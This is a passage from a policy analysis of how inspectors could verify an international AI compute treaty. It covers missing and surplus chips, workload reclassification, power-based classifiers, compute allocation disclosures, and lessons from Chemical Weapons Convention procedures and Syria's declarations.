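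Inspectors may also find more chips than the party declared. The cause is often ordinary, such as new racks that arrived before anyone registered them or spares that a clerk left out. At nuclear plants that hold countable items, the IAEA expects a surplus to be investigated just as a shortage would be, even though nothing is missing. It also has an inventory code, GA, for unforeseen material that turns up between inventories.

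A surplus shows that chips can reach the site without entering the register. If 600 arrived that way, others may have gone to places that inspectors do not visit. The party may also have moved registered chips elsewhere, replaced them with unregistered ones, and brought in too many. Or the surplus may consist of chips that an earlier inspection recorded as missing. Inspectors should check the serial numbers against every site's list of missing chips, and then ask the supplier who bought them.

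Smuggling makes the supplier's answer less useful. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that counting chips on site works only if governments also prevent smuggling. Cameras can show that registered chips stay in the building, but they can't reveal chips that were never registered. A supplier knows its first customer, but if that customer resells the chip through a series of dealers, the supplier may report the sale honestly and still name the wrong country. The second-hand market makes this easier, because ordinary buyers and sellers already trade large numbers of retired chips.

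A mismatch can still give inspectors a lead on the smuggling route if the supplier's records show that it sold a surplus chip to a company in another country. A match is less reassuring, because a dealer who sells chips illegally has a reason to report them as scrapped or still in stock. Records of returns deserve more trust than records of sales, since the vendor had the chip when it recorded the return. But if the vendor is in the country under inspection, the government could order it to confirm returns that never happened, so inspectors there would need to see the returned chips for themselves.

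## Reclassified workloads and repurposed clusters as explanations

Inspectors can use serial numbers and repair records to establish where a chip is, but not what it has been used for. A chip can be used to train a model one day, serve customers the next and then sit idle, and it will look the same in its rack throughout. If a party's declared use of computing does not match what inspectors observe, the party can say that the work was permitted but recorded in the wrong category, or that a cluster had been switched to a different use. Moving a job or a cluster from one declared category of use to another is called reclassification. Honest data centres do it all the time, so it is also a convenient excuse for a violation.

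### Why a label is harder to check than a chip

Categories of use usually depend on purpose, but chips can do much the same work for different purposes. For example, a company may run inference (using a finished model to produce output) on programming questions to serve a customer, test the model's safety or produce examples for training the next model.

Reclassifying a job does not change the total number of GPU-hours, so it might seem unable to explain the 4% gap between the meters and the log at the hypothetical data centre. But analysts have to assume a mix of work when they convert energy into GPU-hours, and a wrong label changes the mix. Suppose a chip uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour of training and 0.5 in an hour of serving customers (illustrative values), and the operator logged 20 million hours of training and 30 million of serving. The analysts would expect

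$$20 \times 0.7 + 30 \times 0.5 = 29 \text{ million kilowatt-hours}$$

Each million hours logged as serving but spent on training would add 0.2 million kilowatt-hours to electricity use. A 4% excess is 1.16 million kilowatt-hours, so 5.8 million mislabelled hours would explain the whole gap even if the log's total hours were right. Those hours would be enough for 20 banned training runs, compared with seven if the gap came from 2 million missing hours instead.

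A permitted change could have the same effect. Kimpson notes that reading a customer's prompt and generating the reply load a chip differently, because computing speed limits reading and memory speed limits generation. If customers began sending longer documents, the site's energy use might rise even though the category of work had not changed.

Power readings can show that the work on a chip has changed without showing what it changed to. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of permitted work, and the model gave similar scores to openly run training, hidden training and work unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore meant only that the chip was doing something unlike the declared work. It also flagged a run that discarded every update and so never produced a trained model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation. The operator may have made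 a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

Inspectors can also cause alarms by recording too little. In one test, Kimpson used only recordings of text generation, and the model raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. In another, Kimpson used recordings from about four minutes of one run, and the model flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### Compute allocation disclosures

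The most detailed scheme for labelling AI work is verified compute allocation disclosure, which Lifland proposed in November 2026. Companies would report how much compute they use for each purpose, and auditors would check the reports. A government could combine these reports into a national declaration.

Lifland wants the reports to cover research as well as large training runs. If a rule delayed only the training runs, a company's researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when it was allowed to train. The agreement would then mostly postpone AI development instead of slowing it.

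Dean and Larsen describe how a company would produce such a disclosure, beginning with a log of every job. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data, any jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent that started it. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. The log includes a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's text.

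The company then converts all its GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the shares considerably. Suppose a company did 10 million hours of research on newer chips and 40 million hours of other work on H100s. Research would make up 33% of its compute if each newer chip counted as two H100s, but 27% if each counted as 1.5. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its conversion ratios so that outsiders can check them.

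Next, a mixture of AI systems and people sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work centrally includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports these. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
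| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Serving customers, output later used for training | 2% |

They put the capabilities total at 66%, so they evidently include the customer output that the company later trains on.

Idle compute needs its own estimate, because subtracting logged hours from available hours would count any job missing from the log as idle. The hypothetical site logged 50 million of a possible 72 million GPU-hours, so 22 million would appear to be idle, and the 2 million in dispute could easily be among them. Inspectors should measure idleness directly where they can. Power readings help because an idle chip draws little current, but idle periods also differ from one another. Kimpson's model wrongly flagged 0.1% of idle recordings on one day and 9% on the next.

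The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods, an estimated error rate, and a list of possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. This seems a good model for a treaty declaration, because an auditor with doubts could report them without accusing anyone. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to one with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures.

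Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction *f* of that compute belonged in the capabilities category, the chance that at least one misplaced project would appear in the sample is

$$1 - (1 - f)^{30}$$

This is 96% if a tenth of the compute is misplaced, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. A reader would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

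Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. According to Lifland, auditors must confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company is not using compute they cannot see. The second check is needed because even perfectly accurate labels would be of little use if a tenth of the company's chips were missing from the log.

### How accurate the disclosures might be

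Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

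A 6% error could matter a great deal. Their main example is a 15% cap on capabilities work, which they estimate would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. If the error were 6% of all compute, a company that reported exactly 15% might be using 21%. If it were 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%. A treaty would have to specify which base applies. At the hypothetical site, 6% of the logged hours is 3 million GPU-hours, enough for more than ten banned training runs. An error of this size might be acceptable in a cap meant to slow research gradually, but not in a ban on individual runs.

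*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* questions whether overall figures, such as the shares of compute used for training and inference, are enough to prevent covert AI development. These figures reveal little about which models a party is running or for what purpose. The paper describes an alternative that captures evidence uniquely identifying every job, which would give inspectors much more to check but require a great deal of new equipment. Parties could combine the two schemes by publicly declaring overall shares and making evidence about individual jobs available when inspectors question how a job was labelled.

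### Defining capabilities work

Even with a perfect log, people would still disagree about what counts as capabilities work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still do this if companies adjust or relabel their work to fall outside the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for improving AI.

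Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information more widely. They accept the boundary will be fuzzy, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out work that speeds up AI. Activities that use very little compute can go in either category. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exception for safety research, the one for product development, or both if experts can't agree on them.

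Chemical weapons inspectors have worked with a definition of this kind for decades. Many toxic chemicals have industrial uses. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify water, but armies also used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This definition covers new chemicals without an amendment, so a state cannot evade it by using an unlisted one.

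Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can check whether the stated purpose requires the quantity they measure. This comparison exposed Iraq's false claim that it had imported growth media for hospitals. An AI agreement could apply the same test by treating all computing on AI chips as capabilities work unless the party intended it for a listed purpose and its type and amount were consistent with that purpose. Doubtful cases would then count as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield recommend.

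### Customer output that becomes training data

Suppose a company spends 10 million GPU-hours answering customers in March, then in September trains a new model on a tenth of those answers. The company's March entry, "serving customers", was correct at the time. Dean and Larsen would put this compute in a separate "trained on" category, which also covers compute used to generate output that the company paraphrases before training on it.

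Inspectors could settle whether the answers were in the training data by comparing the dataset recorded for the September run with transcripts from March. They would find exact copies easily, but paraphrases would be harder to match, and there would be no transcripts for customers whose text the company had agreed not to keep.

Comparing texts cannot settle how many hours to reclassify, so the agreement would have to specify this. It might count all 10 million GPU-hours, or only the 1 million from the tenth of the service that produced the training data. It would also have to specify whether the hours count toward March or September. September seems better, because the company would not have to correct a report that was true when filed. If the hours counted toward March, an honest company could appear to have broken its cap six months before it made the decision that led to the reclassification.

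The problem is harder when a company always meant to train on the output. In one common method, a model attempts many tasks and developers use the attempts to train it further. Most of that computing may be inference, and on a power meter it could look like serving customers. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work because it supports training. The job log would usually show the difference, since customer requests come from customer accounts.

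### Safety work that also improves capabilities

Researchers might train a model to follow instructions more reliably so that it does less harm, and find that it also becomes more useful. Inspectors could test the model before and after this training to see whether it had improved at programming or science. The tests would show the effect on that model, but not whether someone could later use the same method to build a more powerful one.

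Dean and Larsen's wording leaves unclear how much improvement makes work count as capabilities compute. They define capabilities compute as work with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also helps safety. Elsewhere they describe the other category as research with minimal effects on capabilities. An experiment that improved a model's programming score by 0.1% would be capabilities work under the first wording and probably not under the second. They say the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot achieve large gains in capabilities outside the capped category. That may be enough for a voluntary report, but a treaty would need one wording, because a party accused of mislabelling would choose the more favourable one.

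A strict definition could discourage safety research. If most of it counts towards a 15% cap, a company may use its allowance for more profitable work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the paper's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a rule that discouraged safety research could do real harm.

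Gan's model also somewhat supports a strict rule. In most versions of the model, committing compute to safety before anyone knew what the safety technology would be had little downside, but this was not true when the safety work also advanced capabilities. One compromise would be to give mixed projects a separate category with its own cap. Inspectors could then accept that a project was real safety research without allowing the company unlimited compute for it.

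### A weather cluster that trained a language model

In the third case, a party declared a cluster for weather modelling, and inspectors found it training a language model. Technical checks could settle much more here, because the two kinds of work are usually very different. Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for air and heat, often in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, while developers mostly train language models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Inspectors could examine the code and data, or rerun part of the job.

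Power readings might give the first warning. Kimpson cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a classifier separated AI training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen. It was less accurate on Kimpson's recordings, where one version misclassified 2.4% of honest prompt-reading as training, and a version hardened against disguised training misclassified all of it. Kimpson's non-AI recordings were of simple test programs, so the results may not carry over to real weather models.

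Some weather services now forecast with neural networks, which they train in much the same way as developers train language models. AI training on a weather cluster therefore does not prove that the declaration was false. A weather service might also train a language model to turn its forecasts into text for the public. The cluster's declared purpose, weather, would then be true in a sense, even though the cluster had trained the kind of model that the agreement was meant to control.

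Only a definition can settle whether that counts as weather modelling. The amount of computation would help inspectors judge, as quantity does for chemicals. A model that writes short forecasts should not need 10<sup>24</sup> operations, where the MIRI draft's ban starts. Because the draft sets its limits in operations, inspectors could find that a run had exceeded one without deciding what the model was for. A smaller run might be lawful even if the declaration was wrong. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three hours to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If it trained for only one hour, the party would not have needed approval, but inspectors would still have found an undeclared use.

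### Testing a claimed change of use

The operator of the hypothetical site might explain the extra energy by saying that 10,000 chips spent ten days reading long documents for customers instead of generating text. Inspectors can test this explanation in four ways.

Inspectors can check whether the operator reported the change before they asked about it. An explanation filed beforehand is more credible because the operator could not have invented it in response to the question. A later report is weaker evidence, but it does not by itself prove a violation, since an honest operator may discover a wrong label only when someone asks.

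They can also compare the claim with logs made at the time. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to read one token, or fragment of text. If the model has 100 billion parameters and an H100 runs at 40% of its rated speed, each chip should read

$$\frac{0.4 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600}{2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 7 \text{ million tokens an hour}$$

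Ten thousand chips would then process about 17 trillion tokens in ten days. If the customer accounts show only 2 trillion, either the chips ran at less than 5% of their rated speed or they were used for something else. Inspectors could compare that speed with the speeds of the operator's other clusters.

This comparison is reliable only if the logs are accurate. *A system overview* describes a way to prevent anyone from rewriting them. Devices on the data centre's network would record what passed between machines and give inspectors a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. The operator would keep the records, so its secrets would stay in the building. Inspectors could later demand a random sample and check that it matched the hashes.

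Rerunning a sample of the jobs provides stronger evidence. If inspectors picked about 410 GPU-hours at random from the site's 50 million, they would have a 90% chance of picking at least one from a mislabelled run of 280,000 GPU-hours. They would then rerun part of each selected job on trusted hardware and compare the outputs. The comparison would need its own tolerance, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different machines. Baker and colleagues also list the reliability of partial reruns against a deceptive party as an unsolved research problem.

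A successful rerun would show that the declared code and data produced the output, but not why the operator wanted it. The rerun could therefore confirm that a job was inference without ruling out that the operator would later train a model on the output.

The fit between the work and the hardware is a weaker test. Training a large model usually needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a small group of chips can often run a trained model for customers. An operator that paid for fast connections throughout a cluster would have to explain why it used the cluster only for small jobs. But companies also buy flexible hardware because they expect their needs to change, so a poor fit is a reason to ask questions, not strong evidence of a violation.

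If the operator reported the change late but the logs and reruns supported its account, inspectors could correct the label and record a late report. A failed rerun would be more serious because it would suggest that the declared job could not have produced the declared output. Even then, the cause might be a missing software version or a hardware fault. *A system overview* recommends that the parties agree beforehand how inspectors should escalate from limited to more intrusive questions until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice.

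*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that technical tools such as these are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably require parties to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. Until those tools exist, an agreement that let data centres keep running would have to rely more on logs, interviews and access to code.

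### Advance notice of a change of use

Requiring notice before any change of use would be the simplest protection against invented explanations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for plants that handle certain listed chemicals. Parties declare what they expect these plants to do in the coming year and must declare any additional planned activity at least five days before it begins. The MIRI draft requires notice only when chips are moved, but a party can change what a cluster does without moving them.

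Notice of a change would give inspectors a date to compare with the logs and time to record the new work so that it did not set off false alarms. A party that had given no notice could not easily claim later that it had planned the change.

But data centres switch workloads far more often than chemical plants change products. Customer demand rises and falls during the day, and operators fill quiet hours with research. If every change needed five days' notice, operators would have to leave chips idle or file so many notices that inspectors could not read them all. The notices could also reveal when a company was about to begin an important project. Honest operators would miss deadlines, and inspectors would spend their time on late paperwork that had nothing to do with prohibited training.

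Advance notice therefore makes more sense for large changes. An agreement could require it when an operator expects to move more than 100,000 GPU-hours from one category to another, and rely on the logs for anything smaller. That threshold is 0.2% of the hypothetical site's monthly use and a little over a third of a banned training run. Related changes would have to be counted together, or an operator could split a large project into several small ones. An operator that had to switch before it could give notice, for example because another site had lost power, could report the change within a day and keep full records for inspectors.

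## Requests for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

When neither logs nor advance notice explains a discrepancy, someone has to send the party a clarification request, which formally asks for an explanation by a set date. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a procedure for such requests, with deadlines from 12 hours to 60 days.

### From a question to a special session

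Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party may ask another about anything that casts doubt on its compliance. The other party must reply as soon as possible, and within 10 days, with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information settles it.

The asker can also go through the Executive Council of the OPCW, which has 41 member states:

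1. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, through the Director-General who heads the OPCW's staff.
2. The party answers within 10 days of receiving it.
3. The Council passes the answer to the asker within 24 hours.
4. If the asker finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council seek further clarification. The Council may call for a group of experts to study the evidence and write a factual report.
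5. If the asker is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.
6. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request reached the Council, the asker can request a special session of the Conference, in which all the parties sit. In an urgent case it need not wait.

The first three steps take 12 days at most, but the timing of the later ones is less strict. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that the experts have no deadline, although their report would have to arrive within the 60 days to be useful. A special session of the Conference needs the support of a third of the members, about 65 of the present 193, and must normally open within 30 days of the request. An unresolved case could therefore take 90 days to reach the full membership.

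A party under suspicion can use the procedure too, by asking the Council to help clear up doubts about its own conduct.

### Challenge inspections

A party can request a challenge inspection without first asking for clarification. An OPCW team can then visit any place under another party's control, declared or not. The U.S. government interprets the convention as also allowing the requesting party to keep sensitive intelligence secret and withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspected state receives notice. That state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it has no right to refuse the inspection.

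The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting state and the inspected state cannot take part, so if both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members abstain or are absent. Some developing countries had wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others had wanted inspections to be automatic.

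Getting into the site takes longer. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, sets out the timetable in a chapter of Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspected state can negotiate over the site's boundary and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors land. Together with the 12 hours' notice, this gives it about five days to prepare. During the wait, the state, and later the inspectors, record every vehicle that leaves, and the inspectors can take air and soil samples just outside the boundary.

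Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, as IAEA inspectors sometimes do. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the team to a random selection of rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

The inspection team's report goes to all the parties and includes an assessment of how well the inspected state cooperated. The Council then considers whether there was any noncompliance and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay part of the cost. The U.S. government maintains that the Council can only "address" concerns about noncompliance, and that each state judges for itself whether a violation has occurred.

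### Why nobody had requested one by 2025

No party had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Robert Mathews recalls in another chapter of Thakur and Haru that in 1992 some people predicted at least three or four such inspections a year.

In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013) takes the absence of challenge inspections as a sign of mutual trust. Gade was a chief inspector at the OPCW, but this interpretation is hard to believe. At a 2003 review conference, the United States openly accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons and said it was worried about Sudan, yet requested no inspection of either country.

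Asada's explanations for why states avoid requesting inspections are more convincing. If inspectors found nothing, much of the public would take that as proof of compliance, even if the state were guilty. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. That would be awkward for the United States, where a 1998 law lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds, although the treaty does not allow this. A request could also reveal what the requesting state's intelligence services know, or damage its relations with the accused state.

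Governments have disagreed about the remedy. Britain wanted challenge inspections to happen fairly often, so that the threat of one would deter cheating. India replied that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". South Africa proposed a less serious, purely technical visit. Its delegate thought a challenge inspection told a party "I am pretty sure you are cheating", whereas a technical visit would mean "I am not sure what is going on here". Britain had suggested something similar in 1989, but developing countries did not want more inspections of their industry. Asada suggests that a state could help overcome the reluctance to request challenge inspections by requesting one of a friendly state over a technical question.

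South Africa's version of these visits seems right for cases of missing chips. If inspectors made such visits in every country from the first month of an AI agreement, over small discrepancies, a visit would carry little stigma by the time a serious case arose.

### What states have done instead

States have mostly preferred to ask for clarification in private. Mathews reports that the United States took its concerns to the countries involved, and that several parties used the Council's clarification procedure. But Gade writes that the OPCW had received no clarification requests by 2013. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the Council must tell the other parties about a request but need not tell the public.

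The OPCW has also sent teams to several countries on terms agreed case by case. It set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question the Syrian government about its declaration. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have formally requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

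In November 2026 the OPCW's head said that some parties had asked for explanations under Article IX about reports of a secret stock of chlorine weapons in Sudan, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). SUNA's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Sudan told the Conference a national committee had begun to check the allegations, which does not establish whether the weapons exist. Sudan is a member of the Council that is examining the matter. Other African states will hold the region's seats from May 2027, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026).

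### New START's consultative commission

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no neutral inspectorate. Each country inspected the other up to 18 times a year and took its doubts to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two delegations could settle a matter only by agreement. This suited two countries that had their own satellites and did not want third parties near their missiles. Either country could raise a technical question in private.

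But the commission could work only if both countries attended. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In August 2022 Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, in November it postponed a session of the commission, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The US State Department had declared Russia noncompliant that January, but other governments had no neutral report to check the claim against. The treaty expired in early 2026 without renewal, according to a summary of recent treaty withdrawals by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. The war in Ukraine had much more to do with this than the commission's design. A neutral inspectorate might not have saved the treaty, but it could at least have recorded who had stopped cooperating.

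### Who may ask, and what counts as an answer

OPCW staff can raise doubts with a state and report any they cannot resolve to the Council, but only a state can request a challenge inspection. An AI agreement should probably not copy this restriction, since states have had many reasons not to make requests. If the inspectorate could make requests itself, as the IAEA does, a question about missing chips would not have to come from a rival state. States should also keep the right to make requests, in case the inspectorate hesitates to question the countries that fund it.

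Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China. If the rule excluding the requesting and inspected states from the Council's vote applied, nobody could vote when one asked to inspect the other, so every inspection would go ahead. That may be better than a veto, but it would leave no check on abusive requests.

Article IX does not say what makes an answer sufficient. In practice the requesting state decides, and the two sides can argue indefinitely. In July 2026 Russia's envoy to the OPCW said that his country had given all its explanations on time and in the same style as its opponents' questions. According to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026), he complained that some delegations wanted an admission of guilt rather than an explanation.

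For chips, negotiators could define a sufficient answer in advance. It might have to give the current location of every missing chip, identified by serial number and supported by a record the operator did not write. An answer that covered 570 of the 600 chips would then leave 30 unexplained. A sufficient answer about computing use is harder to define because it depends on logs and reruns that may be unreliable.

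Under Article IX, failing to answer a request has no automatic consequence. The requesting party can take the next step on its own, but a vote is needed before the Council can demand that a party correct the problem by a set date or the Conference can restrict the party's rights. In an AI agreement, a party could gain a lot from delay, so a missed deadline should have an effect without a vote. For example, the discrepancy could be reclassified as an anomaly, and inspectors could get access to any place the party has mentioned. A missed deadline should not lead directly to a finding of noncompliance, because an honest party may have lost its records. A party that had sent a partial answer could get one short extension.

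A reasonable compromise on publicity would be to keep a new request between the inspectorate and the party that receives it, and to tell all the other parties if it is still open at the deadline. If every request were public, a false alarm could move a company's share price or reveal the location of a sensitive site, and operators would be slower to admit mistakes. Complete secrecy would let two powerful countries agree to hide each other's problems.

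### A timetable for the 600 chips

How quickly a party should have to answer depends on what the missing chips could do in the meantime. A banned training run takes about 280,000 GPU-hours under the MIRI draft's assumptions, so *n* missing H100s could finish one in

$$t = \frac{280{,}000}{24\,n} \text{ days}$$

Six hundred chips could complete a banned run in 19 days. Under Article IX, a direct question followed by one round through the Council can take 22 days. In the 90 days before a special session of the Conference, the same chips could deliver 1.3 million GPU-hours, enough for more than four banned runs.

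A faster timetable might look like this:

| Time after the scan | Step | GPU-hours 600 chips could deliver by then |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Inspectors give the operator the 600 serial numbers, watch the exits and secure copies of the logs | 0 |
| 1 day | The operator says where it believes each chip is | 14,400 |
| 3 days | The operator produces any chips still on the site, and inspectors scan them | 43,200 |
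| 5 days | The party files its written answer, with outside records for each remaining chip | 72,000 |
| 8 days | Inspectors check a random sample of the explanations and visit repair centres or warehouses | 115,200 |
| 10 days | The inspectorate tells all parties how many chips remain unexplained | 144,000 |
| 14 days | If more than 16 remain, the political body meets | 201,600 |

The political body would meet before the chips could finish a run that had begun on the day of the scan. But the chips may have left the site long before that scan. If the previous scan was a month earlier, they could already have finished one run and begun another. A deadline for answers limits only what happens after inspectors notice the discrepancy, so it cannot replace frequent scans.

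The deadlines should also depend on the size of the gap. If 5,000 chips were missing, they could complete a banned run in a little over two days, so the party should have to answer within hours. Sixteen chips would need two years, so the answer could wait until the next update of the register.

### Where chemical deadlines fit compute badly

A five-day delay at the gate is tolerable in chemical weapons inspections because traces of production are very hard to remove. Asada cites an arms control expert who expected modern equipment to find traces in the reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning. Chips leave no residue, and the missing 600 would fill 75 servers, which a crew could load onto a truck or two within a day. An operator could delete a log in seconds. Inspectors would therefore need to secure the exits and the logs before asking any questions. The rules on managed access would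 also have to change, because logging off a computer protects a chemical company's secrets without hiding its chemicals, but in a data centre it could hide the violation.

Ten days is too short for other questions. Finding the cause of the 4% gap between the meters and the workload log, for example, could take months of test jobs and readings. A foreign repair company may take weeks to confirm what it received. If the party had to settle everything in ten days, an honest operator might guess at an explanation and later have to withdraw it, which would look worse than having said nothing. The agreement could allow ten days for records the operator already holds and 60 days for new measurements, as long as inspectors could monitor the site throughout.

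Meeting short deadlines also depends on arranging entry points and visas for inspectors. The OPCW found that by May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point, and 20 had not given usable information about visas. A right to arrive on 12 hours' notice is of little use if the visa takes three weeks. An AI inspectorate could avoid many of these delays by stationing staff permanently in the countries with the most data centres.

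### The burden of trivial requests

An inspectorate that must investigate every missing chip may have no time for serious cases, and a party with something to hide could make this worse by filing complaints about everyone else. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was already short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

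False alarms raised in good faith would probably be manageable. If monthly tests at 500 sites produced 60 a year and each took ten days to close, fewer than two would be open at any time. Even if each took 60 days, only about ten would be open. A hostile party that filed one request a day could keep 60 open under a 60-day deadline.

Several rules could reduce the load. Software could check missing serial numbers against other sites' registers before any person looked at the list. Inspectors could combine related requests and leave gaps of a few chips for the next regular visit, while still counting them towards the party's total.

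A quota like New START's would make the inspectorate's workload predictable, but a party could wait until its rival had used up its requests and then cheat. Charging for abusive requests is safer, but it may also discourage honest ones. A suspicious government often has weak evidence because the other side has hidden the rest. The charge should therefore apply only to a party that repeatedly files requests the inspectorate finds baseless.

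## Repeated corrections to a declaration: Syria's chemical weapons

A party can answer every clarification request by amending its declaration. One amendment is routine, and inspectors should welcome it. But Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times between 2013 and 2024, and the OPCW still could not confirm that the result was accurate and complete. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors into sites and archives, and they found bombs and rockets not listed in any of the amendments. The case is a rare chance to compare what inspectors suspected with what they later found.

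### A declaration written in 39 days

Syria submitted its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. The month before, a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria filed its full declaration on 23 October, with help from OPCW staff, during a civil war. Even an honest government might have left things out in those conditions. MIRI's draft AI treaty would allow 120 days for the first chip register, and the register would probably still contain many mistakes.

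According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and by July 2018 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, although Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, recalls claims on social media that Syria therefore had no chemical weapons left. Scanning every chip in a register would likewise check only the chips that had been declared.

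### How the assessment team worked

Several member states questioned the declaration at a Council meeting in April 2014. The Director-General responded by sending experts from his own staff, later known as the Declaration Assessment Team, to check whether the declaration was accurate and complete. The team first showed Syria its methods and criteria. It then reported each significant gap or inconsistency to the Council as an "outstanding issue", which stayed open until the team could resolve it.

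The team wanted original records, but Syria said that many did not exist or were unobtainable, so the two sides agreed on other ways to get the information. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* lists more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews, 40 visits to chemical weapons sites and 160 samples. It also lists more than 100 documents from Syria, very few for a programme active for over four decades.

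Syrian officials witnessed the interviews and the sampling, and the team gave Syria copies of all recordings and results. Sharing results makes it harder for a party to claim that inspectors invented them. But an employee who knows about a hidden workshop is unlikely to mention it in front of a government official. The party also learns what inspectors know, so it can admit only that. An AI inspectorate should probably share its measurements but interview engineers in private.

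By September 2023, the team's work had led Syria to file 17 amendments. They added a production plant, four research facilities, research on five chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. The team had raised 24 issues and closed only four. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) gives totals of 20 amendments and 26 issues for October 2024.

### Explanations that kept changing

Syria's first declaration listed four chemical warfare agents, and Syria added a fifth after talks with the team. Samples then pointed to five more, and most of the sample results showed unexpected or undeclared compounds. Syria admitted to research on one of these five agents. The other four were still unexplained in July 2016, when the Director-General reported to the Council in the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016).

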